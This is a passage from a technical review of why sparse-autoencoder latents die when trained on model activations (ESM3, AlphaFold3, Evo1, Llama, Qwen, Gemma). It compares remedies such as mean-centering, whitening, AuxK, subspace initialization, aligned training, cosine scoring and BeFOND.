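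The formula also predicts too many deaths when the signal has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations above zero, not 4.3. Such extremes can activate a latent that the formula counts as dead. Replacing $C$ with 8 lowers the predicted dead-by-ReLU fraction at $\gamma = 8$ from 30% to 16%. Across layers of ESM3 and the related model ESM2-650M, the error was mostly 5 to 15 percentage points for $\gamma$ between 5 and 15. Heavy tails are easy to detect by computing each dimension's kurtosis, a standard measure of how common extreme values are.

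### Two routes back to life

A dead latent can revive only if something else in the SAE changes. To find out what changes, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with $\gamma = 20$ and compared normal training with runs where the shared bias $b$ was frozen.

Most dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 steps, whether or not the bias could change. At first, the latents aligned with the mean have to reconstruct it, so their activations grow. Once they can reconstruct it, their activations shrink, which lowers the score needed to enter the top $k$, so other latents can enter.

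Dead-by-ReLU latents revived much more slowly, and with the bias frozen they stayed dead for the whole run. Because the SAE subtracts $b$ from its input, the shift is $w_i \cdot (\mu - b)$, which disappears as $b$ approaches the mean. In the three-dimensional example, the third coordinate of $b$ has to rise above 2.5 before the latent activates on the second input.

The larger $\gamma$ was, the longer the bias took to learn the mean:

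| γ | Share of the mean learned by the bias | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | About 99% | 200,000 |
| About 20 | About 90% | 2 million |
| 30 or more | 50% to 70% | 2 million |

At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient on an encoder weight scales with the input's value, while the gradient on a bias doesn't. If a dimension always equals 1,000, a tiny change to a live latent's weight there has a large effect, but the bias has to move the full 1,000. Second, live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have pushed the bias towards it. When the team froze everything except the bias, it learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

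On AlphaFold3 activations, the bias moves toward the mean far too slowly. The activations have 384 dimensions and a mean of length about 80,000. With Adam, a bias entry moves by at most roughly the learning rate at each step when its gradients agree. At the highest rate the team tried, 0.001, each entry could move by about 100 in 100,000 steps, so the whole bias could cover at most 2.4% of the distance to the mean. In practice, it covered less than 0.3% in that many steps.

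This is why $\gamma$ predicts how many latents start dead but not how many recover. One layer of ESM3 has the same $\gamma$ as AlphaFold3, about 15, and in both cases 98% of latents started dead. The mean in the ESM3 layer is only about 500 long, though. After equally long training, the dead fraction had fallen to 83% there but was still 98% for AlphaFold3. (The 72% quoted at the start for AlphaFold3 presumably comes from a longer run, since the comparison across models used up to a million steps.)

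### What AuxK does when the mean is large

Like Li's version of AuxK, the one in this study gives no gradient to dead-by-ReLU latents. In the detailed results, dead-by-TopK latents revived at about the same speed with and without AuxK, although the paper's introduction describes AuxK as helping by reviving them sooner. AuxK also did not make the bias learn faster.

It prevented new deaths. As the activations of the latents aligned with the mean shrink, some of these latents fall below zero on every input and become dead-by-ReLU, which Simon and colleagues call collateral death. At $\gamma = 14$, dead-by-TopK latents fell by 52 percentage points during this phase, while dead-by-ReLU latents rose by 15. At $\gamma = 30$, the fall was 32 points and the rise was 31, so the total barely changed even though many individual latents had switched. Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, showed the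 same pattern, with a fall of 79 points and a rise of 76.

AuxK gives dead-by-TopK latents a gradient that helps keep them above zero during this phase. It prevented almost all collateral death up to $\gamma = 20$, but almost none at $\gamma = 30$, because the pre-activations fell too far. At $\gamma = 30$, most dead-by-ReLU latents were also dead from the start, so preventing new deaths would have helped less.

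However, AuxK did eventually reduce dead latents to roughly the level that mean-centering reached in another test on artificial data, with $\gamma = 40$, after about 800,000 steps. But in a sweep of learning rates at the same $\gamma$, more than 84% of latents stayed dead with AuxK at every rate except the highest. AuxK can apparently work at high $\gamma$, but not reliably. The study didn't test a version of AuxK that keeps negative pre-activations, as Zhuo and colleagues' version does.

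### Starting the bias at the mean

Mean-centering sets $b = \mu$ before the first training step, so the SAE doesn't have to learn the mean during training. This removes the shift from every pre-activation. In the example, subtracting $(2, 2, 10)$ changes the latent's pre-activations from $-3$ and $-1$ to $-1$ and $1$, so it now activates on the second input. The method needs one pass over a sample of activations and adds no computation to each training step. Anthropic's rule for setting encoder biases from data has a similar effect on the offset.

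In untrained SAEs, mean-centering reduced the dead fraction from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3. During training on a middle layer of ESM3, the dead fraction stayed near zero with centering, compared with about 75% without it and 25% with AuxK. If AuxK adds 10% to the compute, then relative to a fully live dictionary, the compute per live latent in that layer was about 4 times as high with neither method, 1.5 times as high with AuxK, and about the same with centering.

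The surviving latents were also more useful. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, and counted the concepts that at least one latent detected well (an F1 score above 0.7, where 1 is perfect).

| Latents | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

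A centered dictionary of 2,048 latents thus found more concepts than an uncentered one four times as wide. The team chose the 187 concepts because SAEs on an earlier protein model had detected them at least moderately well. This choice shouldn't favour centering, but it means the counts don't show how much of biology either dictionary covers. On artificial data with $\gamma = 40$, centering raised the average similarity between each true direction and its closest latent from 0.38 to 0.97.

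A low dead fraction alone would not have shown this benefit. Rescaling each ESM3 activation vector to a standard length, without centering the SAE, reduced the dead fraction to about 20%, but the resulting dictionary found fewer concepts than one with no remedy. Even in the centered dictionary, only about 5,000 of the 8,192 latents scored above zero on a test of whether the inputs that most strongly activate a latent resemble one another.

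The choice of center also matters, because in 4 of the 19 models a few extremely long activation vectors pull the mean far from the typical input. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents started dead without centering, 92% with centering on the mean, and none with centering on the geometric median. The team therefore recommends the geometric median, which Gao and colleagues also used, and estimated it from only 500 tokens.

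Centering also helped ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. On the vision model DINOv2-L, it reduced the dead fraction of a JumpReLU SAE from 63% to zero. On AlphaFold3, the dead fraction also reached zero, but more than 640 latents were active on each input against a target of 64, so this hardly counts as a success. Centering can't prevent deaths caused by training itself. A centered ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 started with no dead latents, but a very strong L1 penalty had killed about 80% by the end of training.

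### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Centering did not eliminate dead latents for the DNA model Evo1, although Simon and colleagues write in their lay summary that it did so in every model they tested. The paper reports that in an untrained SAE on Evo1's middle layer, 96% of latents were dead without centering and 73% with it. After training, about 58% were still dead.

Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 99% of their variance lies in just 4 directions. To see why this kills latents, suppose every centered activation lies on a single line, so $x - \mu = s\,u$ for a fixed direction $u$ and a varying number $s$. Each pre-activation is then $s\,(w_i \cdot u)$, so one fixed set of $k$ latents scores highest whenever $s$ is positive, and another does whenever $s$ is negative. At most $2k$ latents can ever activate. With $k = 64$, that is 128 of 8,192, and the other 98%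 are dead-by-TopK. When the variance lies in a few directions instead of one, more sets of latents can reach the top $k$, but latents aligned with the strongest directions still dominate.

Simon and colleagues measure how evenly the variance is spread with the effective rank. If $p_j$ is the share of variance along the $j$-th principal component (the independent directions of variation, in order of strength), the effective rank is

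$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big) .$$

It equals the number of dimensions when all shares are equal and 1 when a single direction holds everything.

PCA whitening removes the imbalance. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations so that each principal component has its own coordinate, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has the same variance, so random latents start with equal chances of firing. The table gives the fraction of latents that are dead in untrained SAEs for some of the layers tested.

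| Model and layer | Effective rank, share of dimensions | No preprocessing | Centered | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07% | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, 1 | 0.12% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| ESM2-3B, 1 | 1.2% | 98% | 26% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.3% | 56% | 2% | 0% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.4% | 99% | 21% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.1% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-2, 11 | 46% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The team also whitened Evo1's activations gradually, shrinking the differences in variance in steps. The dead fraction fell steadily and reached zero about 60% of the way to full whitening. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the uneven variance causes the remaining deaths. Scaling each original dimension separately, without the rotation, only reduced the dead fraction from 73% to 49%, because it doesn't remove correlations between dimensions.

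They suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This threshold seems reasonable as a warning sign but too strict as a rule, because three of the eight models whose listed layer falls below it had less than 3% of latents dead after centering alone. Counting the dead latents in a centered, untrained SAE is an easy and more direct way to tell whether whitening is needed.

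If an SAE is trained to reconstruct whitened activations, a direction that originally had a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the strongest one, even if it contains only noise. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, kept the original error measure by reversing the whitening before computing the error. In their tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the accuracy with which a single latent could identify a concept rose from about 75% to 81%, but the share of variance explained still fell by about 5%. They studied interpretability rather than dead latents, so their results don't show whether whitening keeps more latents alive in language models.

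### Attention outputs

Uneven variance also occurs inside language models. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of attention blocks with those of MLP blocks and with the residual stream. They collected 10 million activation vectors at each site in models including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. The effective rank of attention outputs was typically about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% at the other sites. Much of the difference comes from the last weight matrix in the attention block, which compresses the combined output of the attention heads.

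These percentages aren't comparable with those of Simon and colleagues. Wang and colleagues calculate effective rank from each direction's share of the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, instead of its share of the variance. This gives higher numbers for the same data. If two directions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, their effective rank is 1.36 by Wang's definition and 1.06 by Simon's.

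The team trained TopK SAEs of several widths on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B to test whether low rank is associated with dead latents. Each SAE had 64 active latents per token. The table gives the share of latents that didn't activate in 10 million tokens.

| Site | Effective rank (of 4,096) | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 67% | 76% | 83% |
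| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 42% | 55% | 67% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 42% | 57% | 67% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 1.7% | 8% | 19% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.08% |

Attention outputs have far more dead latents. The team found the same pattern in the published Llama Scope dictionaries, so He and colleagues' remark that dead latents were "rarely an issue" doesn't hold for attention outputs. But effective rank explains less within each kind of site. Layers 15 and 23 of the residual stream have almost the same rank, yet at the largest width 19% of latents were dead in one and 0.08% in the other. With only 32 latents active per token, the figures were 61% and 1%.

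The mechanism probably also differs from Evo1's. If the variance were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the pre-activation variances of random latents would differ by only about 4%, so no small group would dominate at the start. In Evo1, where the variance is concentrated in 3 or 4 directions, the differences are about as large as the variances themselves. Most latents on attention outputs therefore probably die during training. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved. They started all biases at zero and, as they describe the SAE, did not subtract the mean, so a large mean could account for some of these deaths, but they did not report $\gamma$.

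Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts the latents in the directions where the activations vary most:

1. Center a sample of activations and find its principal components.
2. Draw random decoder columns as usual.
3. Project each column onto the strongest 768 of the 4,096 components.
4. Copy the columns into the encoder rows, as in tied initialization.

Training then proceeds as usual, and the latents can leave this subspace. Any number of components from about 256 to 2,048 worked. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made results worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right directions.

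The next table gives the number of dead latents among 32,768 on attention outputs.

| Model and layer | No remedy | AuxK | Active Subspace Initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 |

AuxK left fewer dead latents in three of the five layers, but Active Subspace Initialization had the lower reconstruction error in all five. This was true even in layer 7 of Llama, where it left 5,000 more latents dead. The latents that AuxK keeps alive evidently don't always contribute much to reconstruction. In blind ratings of 50 latents from an ordinary dictionary and 50 from one with the new initialization, the two groups were about equally interpretable.

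At a width of about 1 million, 87% of latents were dead without a remedy. The new initialization alone left more dead latents than AuxK did. Combining the initialization with a different optimizer, SparseAdam, reduced the dead fraction to under 1% and gave the lowest error. SparseAdam updates a latent's weights and running averages only when the latent has a gradient, which should prevent the oversized updates that ordinary Adam gives a latent after a long period of inactivity. The optimizer may therefore account for much of the reduction at this width.

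Active Subspace Initialization made little difference on the residual stream, where the variance is already spread widely. It also failed in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs that start with many active latents and gradually reduce the number, which is a common way to keep latents alive. In these SAEs, the latents drift out of the chosen subspace during the early phase. Wang and colleagues suggest first reducing the activations to their main components, training on those until the number of active latents is low enough, and then continuing in the full space.

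The method doesn't suit Evo1 either. Keeping 768 components retains the same 4 dominant directions, so the same latents keep being selected. Simon and colleagues got few dead latents only by keeping 1 or 2 components, which confines the whole dictionary to a line or a plane at initialization.

### What this explains in language models

In ordinary language models, $\gamma$ is often low and centering changes little. SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Pythia had few dead latents with or without it. Before training, however, 33% of latents were dead at one layer of GPT-2 and 68% at one layer of ModernBERT, and centering reduced both figures to zero. When the mean is small, training alone can often revive these latents.

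The tests on language models were also easy, because the models were small and, with 64 of 8,192 latents active, the average latent activated on one token in 128. Large means probably can't explain the worst dead fractions in the wide dictionaries from earlier sections. The dead-by-ReLU formula doesn't depend on width, so a large mean would have killed about the same share of latents in all three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Only 2% were dead in the narrowest one, and those SAEs had no subtracted bias that could have revived such latents, so a large mean can account for only about 2 of the 65 percentage points in the widest. A large mean is also an unlikely cause of the dead latents that Gao and colleagues saw on GPT-2, because their shared bias started at the geometric median.

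Uneven variance is harder to rule out, because it depends on which tokens one includes. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced that share from 97% to 3%. A direction that dominates on only one token per text shouldn't kill many latents, since they can still activate on the others. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the share stayed at 99.7% without the first token. Running an untrained SAE on that model's activations, centered and then whitened, would show whether uneven variance can kill latents in a language model's residual stream as it does in Evo1.

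## New encoder designs that aim to keep latents alive, 2026

Three designs from 2026 change how the encoder scores its input, whereas mean-centering and whitening change the input itself. Aligned training links each encoder row to its decoder column, cosine scoring compares directions and largely ignores lengths, and BeFOND replaces the encoder with a procedure that compares the latents with one another. All three left few dead latents in at least some tests, but their results show that dictionaries with equally few dead latents can differ widely in what they detect.

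### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder row $w_i$ and decoder column $v_i$ at 1 throughout training. This value comes from the case of an SAE with one latent and no biases. If the input is $c\,v_i$, a multiple of the latent's decoder column, the output is $(w_i \cdot c\,v_i)\,v_i$, which matches the input exactly when $w_i \cdot v_i = 1$. In published dictionaries for Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, this product clustered near 1 for many latents and near 0 for many others. In another Pythia dictionary, latents with a higher product were more likely to have a close match in a separately trained SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat more interpretable (0.32).

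To enforce the constraint, training adjusts a free vector $h_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = h_i + \frac{1 - h_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i .$$

The second term adds the multiple of the column needed to bring the dot product to 1. With $v_i = (1, 0)$ and $h_i = (0.4, -0.75)$, the dot product is 0.4, so the formula adds 0.6 times the column and gives the row $(1, -0.75)$. This is the row from the GPT-4 section that permanently tied weights can't represent. Weight tying also reduced the number of dead latents in Brzozowski and Chung's tests, but it made reconstruction worse.

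The constraint should help in two ways. First, every row keeps a component along its column, so a latent can't drift into activating on inputs unrelated to what it adds to the reconstruction. Tied initialization ensures this only at the start of training. Second, the row can't become shorter than $1/\lVert v_i \rVert$, so an L1 penalty can't silence a latent by shrinking its row towards zero.

Aligned training can make latents less likely to die, but it can't revive a dead latent and doesn't remove the effect of a large mean. Brzozowski and Chung therefore overstate their result when they describe it as eliminating dead latents structurally. The stuck latent in the earlier examples satisfied the constraint, since its row and column were both $(0, 1)$ and their dot product is exactly 1, but its bias of $-4$ kept it dead. The row $(0, 1, -0.4)$, which a large constant input coordinate kept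 silent, also satisfies the constraint if the column is $(0, 1, 0)$.

Aligned training prevented most deaths in experiments by Brzozowski and Chung, who trained dictionaries on 50 million tokens from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In ReLU dictionaries of 4,096 latents, about 20% of latents were dead with ordinary training and almost none with aligned training. This raised the number of live latents by a quarter and, because the constraint adds very little computation, cut compute per live latent by about a fifth. Reconstruction also improved. On Pythia, the method also worked with a penalty that gradually approaches a count of active latents. Without aligned training, about 27% of latents were dead under that penalty.

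The evidence for wider dictionaries is harder to judge. At about 65,000 latents on Gemma, aligned TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries had fewer dead latents than ordinary ones, but the paper plots these results without giving percentages. It also doesn't report whether the ordinary dictionaries used AuxK, which would normally leave few dead latents, or whether their encoder rows started parallel to their decoder columns. If the rows didn't start parallel, part of the benefit may come from tied initialization.

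The aligned dictionaries did better on some other measures. Their columns were more similar across two runs from different random starts. In another test, the researchers switched off the latents for a misleading attribute that a classifier had learned to rely on, such as gender when predicting a profession. On Pythia, aligned dictionaries allowed cleaner removal of the attribute at every sparsity tested. On Gemma, ordinary dictionaries were slightly better up to an L0 of about 110.

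### Scoring by angle

An ordinary pre-activation depends on length as well as direction, because the dot product of $x - b$ and $w_i$ is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Most current language models rescale each activation vector before an attention or MLP block reads it, so the model itself largely ignores the vector's length. *Size Doesn't Matter* therefore replaces the dot product with

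$$z_i = s\, \lVert x - b \rVert^{a} \cos(x - b,\, w_i) + b_i .$$

If $a = 0$, the score depends only on the angle. If $a = 1$, the score is an ordinary dot product with a unit-length row, multiplied by $s$. Training adjusts both $s$ and $a$, with $a$ starting at 0. In one version, all latents share $a$ and $s$. In the other, each latent has its own scale and its own offset from a shared exponent. No latent's exponent rose above 0.5.

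Input length matters most in BatchTopK, where all the inputs in a batch share a fixed number of activations. Suppose a batch has two inputs, of lengths 10 and 1, and two activations to share. Latents A and B have cosines of 0.3 and 0.25 with the long input, and latent C has a cosine of 0.9 with the short one. If all encoder rows have length 1, the dot products are 3, 2.5 and 0.9, so A and B activate and C doesn't. If the encoder used cosines instead, C and A would activate. If C detects something that appears only in short activation vectors, it could stay inactive indefinitely under dot-product scoring.

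In per-token TopK, the input's length affects the ranking only when the latents have biases, but the length of the encoder row always matters. Without biases, a latent with a row of length 3 and a cosine of 0.3 outranks one with a row of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Cosine scoring removes this advantage too.

To see how much this helps by itself, the study trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Qwen3-8B for 50 million tokens without AuxK. The table compares the dot product with the version with an exponent for each latent. The last column assumes that cosine scoring lengthens training by 10%, as it did in the study's larger runs.

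| Layer | Dead, dot product | Dead, cosine | Increase in live latents | Change in compute per live latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 1.5 times | −27% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 times | −31% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 3.3 times | −67% |

Cosine scoring was therefore worth the extra compute at all three layers, but it left many latents dead. AuxK adds a similar amount of compute in OpenAI's code, and in a longer run at layer 18 it left almost none dead, even with the dot product. If the only goal is to reduce dead latents, AuxK looks like the better choice on this model. The version with a single shared exponent did slightly worse than the dot product at layer 18, with 85.3% dead.

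The effect was much larger on Gemma 2 2B. In dictionaries of 9,216 latents at three layers, 54% to 69% of latents were dead with dot-product scoring, compared with at most 0.1% with cosine scoring and a shared exponent, though the counts of live latents in the same results imply a slightly higher figure for the latter, up to 2%. But in a separate experiment at the middle layer, with the same width and amount of data, 41% were dead with the shared exponent and 20% when each latent had its own. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the near-zero result needs replication.

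Cosine scoring can also kill latents if the scale is wrong. Without the factor $s \lVert x - b \rVert^a$, scores can't exceed 1 (ignoring the bias), so the decoder can't reproduce vectors that are hundreds of units long. When this factor was left out, 97% of latents died. On Mistral-7B, every latent died when the scale started at 64, ten times the typical activation length at layer 8. Setting the starting scale to the average activation length fixed this.

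Giving each latent its own unconstrained exponent also risked killing latents. At layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, latents with slightly larger exponents were selected more often, which raised their exponents further. About 43,000 of 65,536 latents died within 500 steps. Anchoring the exponents to a shared value reduced the final dead fraction from 83.4% to 0.4%. The new encoder itself caused these failures, so teams adopting it should still count dead latents early in training.

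### Live latents that detect length

The study's main comparison, which kept AuxK on, used BatchTopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B for 500 million tokens. With either dot-product or cosine scoring, at least 99% of latents were alive and the dictionary explained about 77% of the variance. But single latents identified concepts more accurately with cosine scoring, averaging 81.3% across eight classification datasets on subjects such as languages, professions and news topics, compared with 66.7% for the dot product. The dot product did better only on the product sentiment dataset.

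The study then paired latents across the two dictionaries when they activated on the same tokens and had similar columns, and found 8,661 matches. With only these latents, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 percentage points to 2.0 in the run the study examined. The other 55,789 live latents in the dot-product dictionary added almost nothing to accuracy. They mostly seemed to respond to vector length, since 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors.

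Even a direct check of interpretability did not reveal the difference. A language model described each of 1,000 latents per dictionary and tried to predict the latent's activations from the description. It succeeded for 20.1% of latents with the dot product and 19.2% with cosine scoring. A latent can be easy to describe without matching any concept that a researcher wants to find.

A smaller experiment more directly separated whether latents survive from whether they are useful. It used AuxK throughout and compared scoring by dot product, by dot product with every encoder row held at unit length, and by cosine. AbsTopK, one of the selection rules, keeps the scores with the largest absolute values.

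| Selection rule | Score | Dead | Single-latent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Dot product | 91.7% | 73.1% |
| TopK | Dot product, unit-length rows | 80.5% | 64.5% |
| TopK | Cosine | 6.1% | 80.2% |
| AbsTopK | Dot product | 92.4% | 69.0% |
| AbsTopK | Dot product, unit-length rows | 0.0% | 66.8% |
| AbsTopK | Cosine | 6.2% | 82.7% |

With AbsTopK, unit-length rows revived every latent, but accuracy fell slightly. Cosine scoring left 6% dead and was far more accurate. Reviving latents evidently didn't make them detect the right things, and neither did rescaling the ESM3 activations in the previous section.

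It is less clear why cosine scoring improves accuracy. The paper attributes about 87% of the gap to concepts that the dot-product dictionary never learned. But in another test, switching a trained dot-product dictionary to cosine scoring without changing its weights raised accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3%, close to the 76.6% of a dictionary trained with cosine scoring from the start. The useful directions must already have been in the dictionary. This test used a tenth of the training data, which might explain some of the conflict, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the encoder computes activations.

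The size of the gap is also uncertain. With the same stated settings and 50 million tokens, the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary scored 53%, 69% and 73% in three experiments. Cosine scoring scored higher each time, by 7 to 12 points, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. On Gemma, the advantage was only 3.4 points.

Qwen3-8B may also be an unusually favourable case for cosine scoring. Some of its activation vectors are dozens of times longer than average, and under squared error a vector 48 times as long as another gets about 2,300 times the weight. Dictionaries trained on vectors scaled to length 1, like those of Gao and colleagues, probably have less to gain.

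### BeFOND

BeFOND, whose rescaled decoder updates appeared in the section on optimizers, has no encoder rows. It treats each latent as either present or absent in an input and estimates the probability $r_i$ that latent $i$ is present. Vafaii and colleagues store this probability as log-odds, $u_i = \ln(r_i / (1 - r_i))$, and revise it over several steps. If the noise in every dimension has variance 1, each step moves $u_i$ in proportion to

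$$v_i \cdot x \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} r_j\, v_i \cdot v_j \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_i \rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\,(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}}) .$$

The first term measures how well the input matches the latent's column. The second subtracts what the other latents probably already explain, and the third sets a minimum amount of evidence. The last pulls the estimate back towards a reference value. That value starts as the latent's usual frequency, and later steps replace it with the latest estimate.

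For example, let $x = (2, 0)$, $v_1 = (2, 0)$ and $v_2 = (1.6, 1.2)$. Ignoring the last term, the evidence for latent 2 on its own is $3.2 - 2 = 1.2$, so latent 2 seems to be present. If latent 1 is almost certainly present, the evidence for latent 2 falls to $3.2 - 3.2 - 2 = -2$. Statisticians call this explaining away. An encoder that computes each score from one fixed projection of the input can't make this correction. Vafaii and colleagues prove that no such encoder can calculate the exact probability when columns overlap, except in special cases.

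Several parts of the method should keep latents alive. The probability $r_i$ is never exactly zero, so every input can update the latent's column at least slightly, and the rescaling enlarges the updates for rare latents. The method also has no separate encoder row that can stop matching the column. In the tests on artificial data, each latent's starting probability had a floor of 1 in 100,000, which acts like a limit on how negative an encoder bias can become.

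### Did more live latents recover more rare concepts?

Vafaii and colleagues tested this on data from *SynthSAEBench* with 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions. They gave each autoencoder as many latents as there were true directions and trained most methods on about 200 million samples. They then matched latents to true directions and measured the average similarity (1 is perfect). They also calculated an F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of the concepts. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated on a million test samples.

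They reran three of the methods with changes meant to prevent dead latents. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries used resampling, and the BatchTopK dictionary used a minimum-firing rule. All three changed recipes also lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of training and used a different target L0. The table gives one run for each changed recipe and three-run averages for the rest.

| Method | Dead of 16,384 | Similarity to true directions | F1 on rare concepts |
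|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU, changed recipe | 367 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, changed recipe | 495 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| BatchTopK, changed recipe | 504 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 149 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Matching pursuit | 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Within each method, the recipe with fewer dead latents recovered more rare concepts. In BatchTopK, the score on rare concepts almost doubled while the number of live latents rose by only 8%, so most of the gain must have come from latents that were already alive becoming better detectors. The lower learning rate or the different L0 may have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from those of the revival methods.

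Comparing methods by their dead latent counts is even less informative. The changed Matryoshka dictionary had 495 dead latents. The ReLU dictionary had less than a third as many, yet it did much worse on rare concepts. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain what remains of the input, had almost none but did slightly worse on rare concepts than the changed Matryoshka dictionary.

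A second experiment used 4,096 latents for the same number of concepts and varied the input dimension. ReLU and matching pursuit had no dead latents in any run, but their similarity scores were about 0.6 and 0.7. At 256 dimensions, where concepts overlapped most, JumpReLU had about 1,235 dead latents and BatchTopK about 162. JumpReLU still recovered the true directions better, scoring 0.56 against 0.49. When the researchers removed the suppressing interactions from BeFOND, leaving only the reinforcing ones, nearly all 4,096 latents activated but the score was only 0.28.

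The minimum-firing rule, MinFire, comes closest to guaranteeing that every latent fires on some inputs. It keeps each latent's highest positive score in every batch, then fills the remaining places as BatchTopK usually does. The rule applies for the first 90% of training. It can rescue latents whose scores rank too low to be selected, but not those whose pre-activations are always negative.

This guarantee uses up much of the sparsity budget. A batch of 1,024 inputs with 45 active latents per input has 46,080 activation slots, and 16,384 latents with one slot each can fill more than a third of them. With 131,072 latents, 32 active per input and a batch of 4,096, the guarantee could fill every slot.

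The rule can also train latents on unrelated inputs. The rarest concepts in the benchmark appear about once in 2,000 samples, so each is absent from about 60% of batches. If a rare concept's latent has any positive score in such a batch, the rule makes it activate on an input that doesn't contain the concept. This may be one reason the BatchTopK dictionary with MinFire did worse on rare concepts than either resampled dictionary. Any method that assigns inputs to every latent in every batch would have the same problem, unless its batches were large enough to contain the rare concepts.

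### Limits of the evidence

BeFOND's current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data. At the full width of the benchmark, it had only 11% more live latents than the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, which is a small gain for so much extra training time. The case for using it therefore has to rest on what its latents detect rather than on how many stay alive.

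The results on Gemma 2 2B give some support for that, but less than the earlier comparison with Gemma Scope suggests, because BeFOND was trained on whitened activations and Gemma Scope was not. An ordinary BatchTopK dictionary trained on whitened activations from 50 million tokens reached 77.3% accuracy, about the same as Gemma Scope's 77.35% after 8 billion tokens. BeFOND reached 78.9%. Its lead over BatchTopK was larger in a test of changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing others, where it scored 82.7% against 74.8%.

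The "rare" concepts in the artificial data are also quite common by the standards of language models. A concept that occurs once in 2,000 samples appears about 100,000 times during training. The widest Sonnet dictionary had an even chance of representing concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens, and BeFOND's results don't show that it could learn concepts that rare.

The researchers who proposed each of the three designs also chose and trained its baselines, and one BeFOND researcher co-wrote the benchmark for artificial data. The largest language model tested has 8 billion parameters. The largest dictionaries had about 65,000 latents for aligned training and cosine scoring and 524,288 for BeFOND, far fewer than the Sonnet dictionaries in which most latents died. Many runs were also short. At layer 27 of Qwen3-8B without AuxK, cosine scoring with a shared exponent had 3.3 times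 as many live latents as the dot product after 50 million tokens, but only 2.4 times as many after 500 million. The advantage could shrink further over the billions of tokens used to train large dictionaries.
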